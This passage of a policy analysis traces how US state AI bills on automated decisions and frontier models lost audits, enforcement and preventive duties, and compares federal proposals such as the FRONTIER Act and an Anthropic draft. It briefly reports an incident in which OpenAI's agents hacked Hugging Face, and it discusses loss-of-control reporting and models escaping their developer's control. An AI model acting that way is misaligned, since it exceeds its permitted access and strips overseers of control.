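- Alder is a start-up with $40 million in annual revenue. It used 3 × 10^26 operations, which cost $250 million.
- Birch has $3 billion in revenue. It used 2 × 10^26 operations, which cost only $70 million.
- Cedar has $900 million in revenue. It used 6 × 10^25 operations, which cost $45 million, but its model performs as well as others trained with more than 10^26.

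| Definition | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Illinois's HB 3506, 2025 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Current laws in California, New York and Illinois | Basic duties | Full duties | Not covered |

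Cedar is no longer covered once legislators remove the performance test from SB 1047, and no later definition covers it again. Birch loses coverage when they add a cost condition and regains it, with full duties, when they replace cost with revenue. Alder had every duty under the cost-based definitions but now has only basic ones, and the acts impose no civil fine for ignoring them.

A $100 million cost condition would exempt Birch because its compute was cheap. At the $35 million Birch paid per 10^26 operations, any model trained with less than about 2.9 × 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million. Under the current laws, the threshold stays at 10^26 operations regardless of price.

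Frontier thresholds have converged. The revenue threshold in SB 53 rose from $100 million to $500 million, the main compute threshold has stayed at 10^26 operations since March 2024, and the cost condition was dropped. If computing prices keep falling and companies keep growing, more developers will meet the fixed thresholds unless legislators raise them.

The three states also converged partly because they copied one another. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three together make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, so a company has little reason to prepare for any other definition.

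### Who is covered and what they owe

Some concessions remove companies or people from a law's coverage, while others only reduce its duties. Coverage clearly shrank in only three of the eight lineages. Connecticut dropped housing, credit and education. California's workplace bills stopped covering job applicants and independent contractors. Its frontier bills stopped covering models like Cedar's and left start-ups like Alder with only basic duties. The changes were mixed in four other lineages, and coverage grew in Texas.

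Duties shrank more consistently, becoming lighter in seven lineages. The result was mixed in the Illinois lineage, which kept the audits and added a registration duty for developers but dropped the check for passages too vague to audit.

Colorado legislators tried to reduce both the number of companies their AI law covered and the duties it imposed. In 2025, SB 25-318 would have extended the exemption for small deployers. A year later, legislators removed that exemption along with most of the duties it applied to. Counting exempt companies would therefore make the 2026 law look stricter, even though it imposes fewer duties.

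The second-strongest pattern, after weaker enforcement, is the replacement of duties to prevent harm with duties to disclose, which appears in five lineages. Capitol Weekly describes AB 331 as an attempt to prohibit algorithmic discrimination, but its successor, AB 1018, ended as a bill on notices, corrections and appeals. Colorado and Connecticut dropped the duty of reasonable care. The frontier laws in California and New York omit the earlier bills' ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Illinois would be a sixth case if SB 3261, which included a ban on risky models, counts as the predecessor of SB 315.

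"Disclosure" means different things in the two families of bills. Frontier developers publish documents that anyone can read. A rejected tenant in Colorado gets information specific to them and can also ask for a correction or a human review, which may change the result. Colorado's law therefore retains more after losing its preventive duties than the frontier laws do, since no outsider can ask a frontier developer to reconsider a release.

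Two lineages do not fit the pattern. Texas still forbids a kind of harm but requires proof of intent. SB 947 still regulates how employers discipline and dismiss workers.

Few bills let individuals sue, and legislators cut those provisions early. AB 331 lost most of its right to sue within weeks of its first hearing, and SB 7 lost all of its own before reaching the governor. Connecticut's bill originally let people file complaints with the human rights commission, which business groups saw as similar to a right to sue, but legislators removed that provision before the first Senate vote. The frontier bills relied mainly on attorneys general for enforcement from the start.

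### Provisions that survived or grew

The cases also contain several changes that run against the pattern, and some of them are substantial.

Colorado removed the exemptions for small deployers, banks and certain federal contractors, and its law may now cover simple formulas as well as AI.

The clearest exception is the audit requirement that Illinois enacted, because the same duty failed in California and New York. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, which New York's final law does not. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, covered employees in Illinois can use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline as well as their employer's anonymous channel.

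The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents in New York's RAISE Act was in the bill from the start and survived the negotiations. Illinois later adopted the same deadline. But New York narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report, so the state will receive reports faster but on fewer incidents.

New York added a new office, fees and registration to the RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it, and Illinois added registration and fees during its two weeks of bargaining. Both states did this while making other parts of their bills less demanding. Late amendments can therefore increase a state's capacity to enforce a law even as they reduce what the law requires.

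SB 1119, California's companion chatbot law, allows private lawsuits for harmed children and requires audits, two provisions that the state's broader bills failed to keep. The law covers only one kind of product, so it does not show that legislators would now accept either provision for hiring software or frontier models.

### How typical the cases are

The eight lineages are a small sample, and they are not independent. The sponsors in Colorado, Connecticut and Texas served on the same multistate steering committee. AB 2930 helped inspire Colorado's first law, and Colorado's second law supplied wording for AB 1018. The three frontier laws share their main definitions. Governor Newsom vetoed and then signed bills in two of the lineages. Grouped by shared texts, the eight lineages are closer to three separate cases: broad automated-decision bills, workplace bills and frontier bills. A count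 of seven out of seven is therefore much weaker evidence than seven independent cases would be.

Some bills may also share a source outside the legislatures. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2026) compared 1,804 state and federal bills with three model bills, including one that the software company Workday reportedly wrote. It counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences of the model, each at least ten words long, had close matches in the bill. Nine state bills met that test for the Workday model, two of them in California. Connecticut's SB 2, which journalists had linked to the model, did not. The comparison found only 25 highly similar matches across all three models, so wholesale copying from them was rare, but the method misses bills that borrow only a single important definition.

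How the cases were chosen is a bigger problem. All eight lineages came back in some form, and seven ended in a law. By contrast, the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reports that only 12% of the AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 became law, and that 81% of those laws placed no mandate on private AI companies. Together, these figures imply that about 2% of the bills became laws with such a mandate. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa's *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later* (2026) reports a similar passage rate, with roughly 100 new laws from more than 1,000 bills.

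A lineage gets several attempts, so it should have a better chance of producing a law than a single bill. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, three attempts would produce a law about 32% of the time (1 − 0.88³). The success rate among the cases here is much higher, at seven out of eight (88%), probably because a clause-by-clause comparison depends on analyses and news reports, which bills attract when they pass or come close.

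The subjects of the eight lineages are less unusual. Pham and colleagues classified 288 of the 1,564 state bills in their sample, about 18%, as imposing duties such as audits, impact assessments and notices on AI companies. Bills on synthetic content and on task forces were more common. Findings about the eight lineages should not be extended to those bills, many of which impose few or no duties on companies.

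A bill's failure does not show that it was too broad. *AI Watermarking* (2026) examined 43 legislative documents on labelling AI-generated content, 32 of them from US states, and found that most of the rejected bills died because the legislative session ended. Such a bill might return unchanged and pass. Sponsors have reintroduced the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act with the same monetary thresholds, though it has not passed. A sample of bills known for their concessions would miss cases like these and overstate how common narrowing is.

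How common it is cannot be determined from the existing datasets. Pham and colleagues analysed only the most recent version of each bill. The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) is a large collection of AI laws, bills and standards. According to *Introducing AGORA*, annotators tag each document by features such as the risks it addresses and its incentives for compliance. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) includes texts and summaries in bulk, which makes it useful for comparing provisions across states. But coverage is incomplete, and when *Exploring California's 2024 AI Bills in AGORA* appeared, the archive held eight of the 18 AI laws that California had enacted in 2024.

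A better test would start with every AI bill introduced in a given year, including those that nobody revived. Researchers could use sentence matching to find later bills with the same sponsor or similar text, then record the four provisions in each version. That would show how many bills return, how many return unchanged, and whether those that return with a narrower scope are more likely to pass.

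## Why the bills narrow where they do

Enforcement weakened in every lineage where it can be compared, and most audit requirements disappeared, but exemptions for small companies followed no trend. Four explanations are plausible, and they differ on when concessions should come and what they should remove.

| Explanation | When concessions should come | What they should remove |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining under a veto | After a veto or the threat of one | Whatever the governor objects to |
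| Industry influence | Whenever companies have access, including early committee stages | Whatever costs organised companies most |
| Federal pressure | After Washington acts or threatens to | Whatever federal officials attack |
| Learning and copying | After an expert report, a cost estimate or another state's law | Whatever looks unwise, expensive or out of step with other states |

Public opinion does not explain why the bills narrow where they do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if development slowed. Legislators still dropped most of the audit requirements they had proposed.

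### A model of repeated vetoes

*Veto Bargaining* (2000), by the political scientist Charles Cameron, analyses how presidents win concessions from a Congress controlled by the other party. In his model, every possible policy is a point on a line, and each side wants the result closest to its own ideal point. The legislature passes a bill, and the executive signs or vetoes it. After a veto, the status quo continues unless the legislature tries again.

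If legislators knew exactly what the executive would accept, they would pass the strictest bill that could get a signature, and there would be no vetoes. The veto would still affect policy, because legislators would write every bill with it in mind. Vetoes happen when legislators misjudge what the executive will accept.

The following example is from *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004), with the numbers multiplied by ten and a governor in place of the president. On a scale of policies, 0 is no law and 10 is the legislature's ideal law. The legislature does not know whether the governor is a moderate, whose ideal is 6, or tough, with an ideal of 2.5.

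A moderate governor, whose ideal is 6, would rather sign a law at 10, which is 4 points away, than have no law, which is at 0 and 6 points away. A tough governor, whose ideal is 2.5, will accept nothing above 5, because a law at 5 is as far from that ideal as no law.

Suppose the legislature thinks both types are equally likely. It also expects that a vetoed bill has a 70% chance of never coming back, since time runs out or other business takes its place. If it opens with 5, either governor signs and the result is 5 points short of its ideal. The alternative is to open with 10 and offer 5 only after a veto:

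| Governor | Chance | Result | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 50% | Signs 10 | 0 |
| Tough | 50% | Vetoes 10, then a 30% chance of a law at 5 and a 70% chance of none | 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5 |

The average shortfall is 4.25 points, which is better than 5, so the legislature opens with 10. If the governor vetoes that bill, the legislature concludes that the governor is tough and proposes 5 the next time.

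A moderate governor whose ideal is 6 would prefer a law at 5 to the first bill, which is at 10, and might veto that bill as a bluff even though it is preferable to no law. Whether the bluff is worthwhile depends on the chance that the bill dies. If that chance is 70%, a veto leaves the governor 4.5 points from the ideal on average (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 6), compared with 4 points for signing. If it is 20%, the average falls to 2 points, and the governor does better to veto.

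The full model predicts that bills passed again after a veto will contain concessions, and that important bills are more likely to return. The record in Congress supports both predictions. Congress made some concession in 80% of the bills it passed again, according to *Cameron*, adambrown.info's notes on Cameron's book *The Presidential Veto*. The book adds that a veto usually kills a less important bill, perhaps because floor time is scarce. Research on vetoes therefore suggests that the bills that return are a select group, which is one more reason not to treat the eight lineages as typical.

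### Three vetoes and two threats

California's SB 7 and SB 947 fit the model best. The later bill removed two of the three things Newsom had objected to, and he accepted the third. Cameron and McCarty predict fewer vetoes of important bills near the end of a session, when an executive has no later round in which to benefit from a bluff. SB 947 reached Newsom in his last year as governor, but one signature is weak evidence for that effect.

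SB 1047 and SB 53 fit the model less well. SB 53 required much less than the vetoed SB 1047, as the model predicts, but Senator Wiener began with a small whistleblower bill, expanded it to include audits and then cut it back, rather than simply making a lower offer. Newsom's objections also do not fall on a single scale, because he wanted both attention to smaller models and lighter treatment of ordinary uses. Nor did legislators have to guess what he would accept. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes that he set up an expert working group when he vetoed SB 1047.

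Cameron's book is mainly about divided government, but both California vetoes came from a Democratic governor facing a Democratic legislature. Virginia's HB 2094 is closer to the book's setting. Governor Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill after a Democratic legislature passed it, but no comparable bill followed. Youngkin may have preferred no law to any version the sponsors would have wanted, and his term ended the next January, so they had a reason to wait. But under his Democratic successor, the legislature passed only a study of independent verification.

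Alternatively, the sponsors may have wanted the veto. In what political scientists call a blame-game veto, legislators pass a popular bill so that voters will see the executive reject it. Gilmour proposes a test in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*: if everyone expected the veto when the bill passed, uncertainty cannot explain the veto. HB 2094 passed on narrow votes in an election year, which is consistent with a blame-game veto. But IAPP reported at the time that it was unclear whether Youngkin would sign, and the sponsors had made concessions that won over Verizon, so they probably wanted the bill to become law.

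A governor's threat to veto a bill can stop it without an actual veto, but the threat can also be a bluff. In New York, Hochul treated California's text as the most she would accept, then accepted a stricter one. Her draft capped every fine at $1 million, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, while the final law allows $3 million for repeat violations. In Connecticut, Lamont's threats stopped two bills in the House, and a third bill, which he had helped write, passed.

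In Colorado's rewrite, the status quo was already a strict law. Suppose the 2024 act sits at 9 on the same scale, the legislature now prefers 6, and the governor prefers 3. The governor gains from signing a law at 6, so the legislature gets the law it prefers. Even people who would have opposed a law at 6 in 2024 now have a reason to support it, which is consistent with the replacement having 45 sponsors.

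The model is weak because it can explain almost any concession. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan removed most private lawsuits from AB 331 long before the bill could reach Newsom. She might have expected a veto, but she might equally have needed votes in committee, and the bill's text would be the same in either case.

### What companies wanted, and what they spent

Research on industry influence describes methods better than it measures results. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Experts described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and remedies policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews. They described direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13, and donations or gifts in only four. Most interviewees worried about industry's influence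 but did not think the industry had already captured US AI policy.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies in 100 news articles 249 instances of tactics that can enable capture, often alongside the claim that regulation stifles innovation. It calls the situation an emergency but says that the study does not measure how much capture occurs. Lamont and Youngkin both made the innovation argument when they opposed AI bills, which could reflect either lobbying or conviction.

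Lobbying records are similarly limited because they don't always show how much a company spent on each bill. Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, its highest quarterly total there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). SB 1047 was before the legislature and then the governor in those months, but the state was also considering a bill to make technology platforms pay news publishers. LAist reports that Google's filing listed more than 30 bills without dividing the sum among them.

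AI developers reported much smaller amounts. OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 on lobbying in California in 2024 and just over $155,000 in 2025, according to Route Fifty (2026). San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $200,000 to influence SB 53, which it later endorsed. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* found that two trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, each registered nearly $200,000 in the first half of 2025. Those totals also covered many bills.

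Campaign money is larger. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include OpenAI's president, had $125 million and had spent against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor. Meta was backing super PACs with $65 million and Anthropic with $20 million. Supporters of regulation raise money too. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul while the RAISE Act awaited her decision, according to San Francisco Public Press. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that two AI safety groups hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other.

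"Industry" also contains at least three groups with different interests. Large developers can accept a law that makes them publish what they already write down. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices in law because such a law costs them little and forces competitors to match them. Trade groups tend to lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, according to a current staffer. Deployers such as hospitals and banks, which do not care about training compute, want fewer duties towards patients and customers, fewer lawsuits, and credit for the rules they already follow.

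These differences match several outcomes. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported an audit requirement that TechNet opposed. Hospitals and lenders won special treatment in Colorado's 2026 law and in the last version of AB 1018.

Under the frontier laws, start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue have only basic duties. This weakens a common theory, argued by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that safety concerns give cover to incumbent firms seeking an advantage. If incumbents had designed the laws to burden small rivals, the laws should apply fully to those rivals. A large developer may accept the exemption because it makes the bill easier to pass and adds nothing to the developer's own costs.

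The best evidence that companies influence a bill is that legislators change a clause after companies object to it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes this happening twice to a California bill on AI training data, with no veto in between. After early objections, committee amendments narrowed the definition of AI and replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". Opponents then complained that the bill still covered too many systems, and the Senate limited it to generative AI.

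In New York, industry lobbying against the RAISE Act failed until it was directed at Governor Hochul, who could veto the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that two industry groups, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, turned to her after they could not stop the bill in the legislature. Senator Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks, and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. Industry influence and veto bargaining therefore worked together in this case, because companies supplied objections and the governor had the power to make the sponsors answer them.

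### Federal pressure came late

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill and failed again, as Dayen reported in *The American Prospect*.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the threat depended on lawsuits, funding and any later act of Congress.

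Most of the major concessions came before the order, and several came before the proposed ban:

| Date | Concession | Federal position |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AB 331 loses most private lawsuits | No ban before Congress |
| August 2024 | SB 1047 loses most penalties for harmless violations; AB 2930 shrinks to employment | No ban before Congress |
| March 2025 | Texas sponsor replaces the duty of care with a test of intent | No ban before Congress |
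| May and June 2025 | Connecticut's Senate drops the duty of care; the RAISE Act loses its audits | Ban pending |
| September 2025 | SB 53 loses its audits | Ban defeated, no order yet |
| By 11 December 2025 | Hochul proposes California's text | Order expected |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its AI Act | Order in force |
| August 2026 | AB 1018 loses its assessments and audits | Order in force |

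The order cannot have caused anything in the first five rows. For Texas, Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* cites pushback from business groups and free-market advocates as the cause. The same article reports that California's privacy agency had proposed weaker AI rules after pressure from Newsom. Legislators therefore had a sign of his views on automated decisions months before he vetoed SB 7.

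Hochul's case is harder to judge. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) described her rewrite when the order was still only planned, but she could have been responding to the plan. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) had already said in June that she might seek changes in exchange for signing. The federal threat may have made California's text more attractive to her, but she did not need it as a reason to bargain.

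The evidence that federal pressure narrowed the bills is strongest in Colorado, where the federal government joined xAI's lawsuit before the legislature replaced the law. Even there, a working group had already drafted much of the new text. Other states kept adding duties after the order. Illinois adopted its audit requirement seven months later, and Newsom cited the lack of federal leadership when he signed new AI laws that September.

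### Advice, cost and borrowed text

If legislators narrowed bills because they had learned that some provisions were unwise, their changes should follow expert advice. In SB 53, legislators included the disclosure rules that California's expert group favoured, but they went against the group's advice by removing outside audits and raising the revenue threshold.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers often get their technical advice from companies with a stake in the answer. When a legislator drops a clause after a developer says it is unworkable, the developer has lobbied successfully but may also be right.

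The response to cost estimates is a clearer case of learning, because the estimates came from public bodies and identified particular areas. AB 2930 was amended in an appropriations committee to cover only employment. AB 1018 dropped criminal justice after the courts complained about the cost. Neither change did much to reduce what the bills required of a private company that screens job applicants.

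*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) offers a reason why notices survived while stronger duties did not. The study draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and on AI laws that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Early AI bills won support from both parties partly because legislators deferred to academics and other nonpartisan experts. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and debate moved to stronger regulatory tools. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, and the study ends before the bills compared here. Still, Connecticut followed a similar course, with its Senate giving far more votes to the version with only notices and appeals than to the one with a duty of care.

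They also describe "subsystem shopping", in which sponsors attach a new issue to whichever established policy area has the most favorable politics. Connecticut's SB 5, which combined AI rules with online protections for children, looks like an example. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that legislatures across the country were narrowing their focus by early 2026. A sponsor who has watched broad bills fail may introduce a narrow one from the start, which leaves no earlier version to compare it with when counting concessions.

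Text reuse is easier to trace than advice. Pham and colleagues found three bills in 2023 that closely matched the model bill linked to Workday, five in 2024 and one in the first months of 2025. They suggest that critical press coverage and advocacy may have contributed to the decline. Civil rights advocates also supply model text, and 12 bills closely matched a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

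The RAISE Act is the most extreme case of copying. San Francisco Public Press calculates that the provisions carried over from SB 53 match California's wording by about 95%. Copying 12 lines was enough to limit most incident reports to events that had already caused harm, a concession California legislators had made three months earlier. The wish for a single compliance standard explains why New York would want the same definitions as California. California's weaker version became the standard because its law came first, so Hochul could not ask California to match New York.

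### Which explanation fits which provision

**Enforcement.** Industry influence is the explanation that best fits the removal of private lawsuits from the bills. The removal happened early, usually before a governor was involved, and it eliminated the risk that deployers and software vendors feared most. Microsoft and Workday supported AB 2930 once it no longer allowed private lawsuits. The lower fines in New York result more from the governor's bargaining power, though companies had asked her to use it.

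Neither expert advice nor federal pressure explains why the auditor mandates were dropped. California's experts wanted outside assessment, and the audits in SB 53 and the RAISE Act were removed before the executive order. The governors' objections don't explain it either. Newsom had not criticised audits in his veto of SB 1047, and New York legislators dropped theirs before Hochul asked for changes. Business opposition is the best remaining explanation. This fits Illinois, where audits survived with the two leading developers in favour. But Illinois also had a supportive governor, so the case cannot separate the effect of the companies' position from the effect of his.

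Copying explains why three states now use the same size threshold, $500 million in revenue, but not where the figure came from. California legislators adopted it in amendments meant to address opponents' concerns. In the bills on automated decisions, some exemptions grew while others shrank or vanished, and no explanation predicts that mixture.

Changes to scope triggers have the most varied causes. Newsom's objections account for much of the change from SB 7 to SB 947, and public costs account for some of the areas dropped from AB 2930 and AB 1018. California copied its "adverse outcome" wording from Colorado. Colorado's narrower test of influence on a decision could reflect business pressure, Polis's long-standing doubts or two years of trying to make the first law workable.

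Correspondence between sponsors, companies and governors' offices could answer some of these questions, particularly who asked for the September changes to SB 53. San Francisco Public Press requested such documents, but Wiener did not respond and legislative officials declined to release them. California's open-records law for the legislature exempts lawmakers' correspondence.

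## What the pattern predicts for frontier AI legislation

If frontier legislation keeps following the pattern, the next state laws will cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and leave enforcement to attorneys general. They will require developers to disclose risks but will not forbid them to release dangerous models. Outside audits are harder to predict, because Illinois's SB 315, the newest template for state laws, kept them after California and New York dropped them.

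Two federal proposals from 2026 offer a first test of the pattern: the FRONTIER Act, which is the main frontier AI bill before Congress, and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues, split evenly between the parties, introduced a shorter bill that covered only frontier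 models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers differently. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

The spending test changes who owes the heavier duties. Suppose a start-up has earned $60 million in three years and spent $1.2 billion. It has only basic duties under the state laws but would be a large developer under the federal bill. A retailer with $5 billion in annual revenue that spends $300 million on AI and trains one frontier model would have full duties under the state laws but basic ones under the bill.

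The bill requires two kinds of outside check. Large developers must hire an auditor every year to see whether they have complied with their own safety framework, under a clause that closely follows Illinois's. Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

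There is no agreed way to make that judgment, and a bad report has limited consequences. The developer must describe how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO then gives an opinion on the response, but the bill does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days, and could then be extended for renewable periods of 90 days. Courts could generally review the order only once it became final. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day and, if the violation was wilful, ten years in prison. No state frontier law gives an official comparable power.

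Ordinary violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, or 1.8% of revenue. Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation would be 0.005% of the same revenue. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in could sue. The bill does not give private individuals a right to sue developers.

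Developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if it hurt nobody. That wording would probably have covered the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

In exchange, states could no longer set their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. This override has no expiry date. States could still protect children and regulate how companies use AI on people, so Colorado's law on automated decisions would largely survive. The override does not clearly cover a direct ban on releasing dangerous models, the duty states have been least willing to enact.

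The House referred the bill to committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But St. George reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon (*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, 2026). Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

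### Federal control without a statute

The executive branch has meanwhile gained some control over model releases without a new law. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reports that President Trump signed an order on voluntary federal reviews of frontier models days before the Obernolte-Trahan draft appeared. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order's "voluntary framework" gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

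On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Around 1 October, AI companies pledged at the White House to regulate themselves.

This informal control currently matters more to the release of the most capable models than the wording of any state law. California's SB 53 could not have kept Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days. But the informal control has no published scope trigger, so developers cannot tell in advance which models it covers, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework. A later president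 could abandon the framework without asking Congress.

Statutory scope still determines who must publish a safety framework, report incidents and pay for an audit. It could also limit the informal system. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls on other grounds, so the clause might change their stated reasons more than their power.

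### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on 16 October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

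| Provision | State pattern | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope trigger | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Frontier models, exact test unclear |
| Size threshold for heavier duties | $500 million in annual revenue | Revenue and AI spending over three years, in two tiers | Unclear |
| Outside checks | None, or an audit against the developer's own framework | The same audit, plus licensed IVOs that judge the safeguards | Evaluators without licences assess models and practices |
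| Enforcement | State attorney general, usually up to $1 million, then $3 million | Federal and state attorneys general, up to $1 million a day | Penalties unclear |
| Stopping a model | Release bans removed | Commerce Department issues an order, courts review it later | Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court |
| State frontier laws | Not applicable | Overridden on three subjects | Overridden, and states could not suspend models |

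The comparison with the FRONTIER Act angered safety advocates most. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

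Blocking a model would also be slow and difficult. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law.

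Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected policies it had advocated openly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

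Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from an unpredictable government. The export-control episode gives Anthropic a fair argument for involving a court before officials can withdraw a model, but it is not a reason to leave evaluators unlicensed. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

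The FRONTIER Act fits the state pattern in its compute threshold and its lack of private lawsuits against developers, but not in its size thresholds, licensed IVOs, daily penalties or emergency orders. However, neither federal text has been through final bargaining, when state bills lost most of their demanding provisions. A better test of the pattern will be which of these provisions remain if a president signs the bill.

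### How fixed thresholds age

The effect of a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations changes over time in two opposite ways. Computing gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to cross the threshold. Training methods also get more efficient, so developers can reach a given level of capability with less computing.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10^26 operations cost $40 million in 2026, that this price halves every two years, and that the computing needed for a given capability halves every year.

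| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed to match a model trained with 10^26 in 2026 | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 million | 10^26 | $40 million |
| 2028 | $20 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | $5 million |
| 2030 | $10 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | $0.6 million |

By 2030, a company with $10 million to spend could train a model that the laws cover. But a developer could match the 2026 model for about $600,000 and have no obligations under those laws. If the 2026 model could help someone make a biological weapon, the $600,000 model could too.

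As more models cross the compute line, the revenue limit increasingly determines which developers owe the full duties. When 10^26 operations cost $100 million, most companies that could pay for them were rich or had generous investors. At $10 million, a bank or supermarket chain could train such a model for its own use and owe the full duties because of revenue unrelated to AI, while a specialist start-up below the revenue limit would owe only the basic duties for a more dangerous model. Inflation slowly lowers the limit's real value. At 3% a year, $500 million in 2036 would be worth about $370 million in 2026 money.

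None of the review mechanisms deals well with this. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, and New York's statute fixes its figures. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them. It could exempt the supermarket chain by raising the compute threshold, but only Congress could extend the law to the cheap dangerous model.

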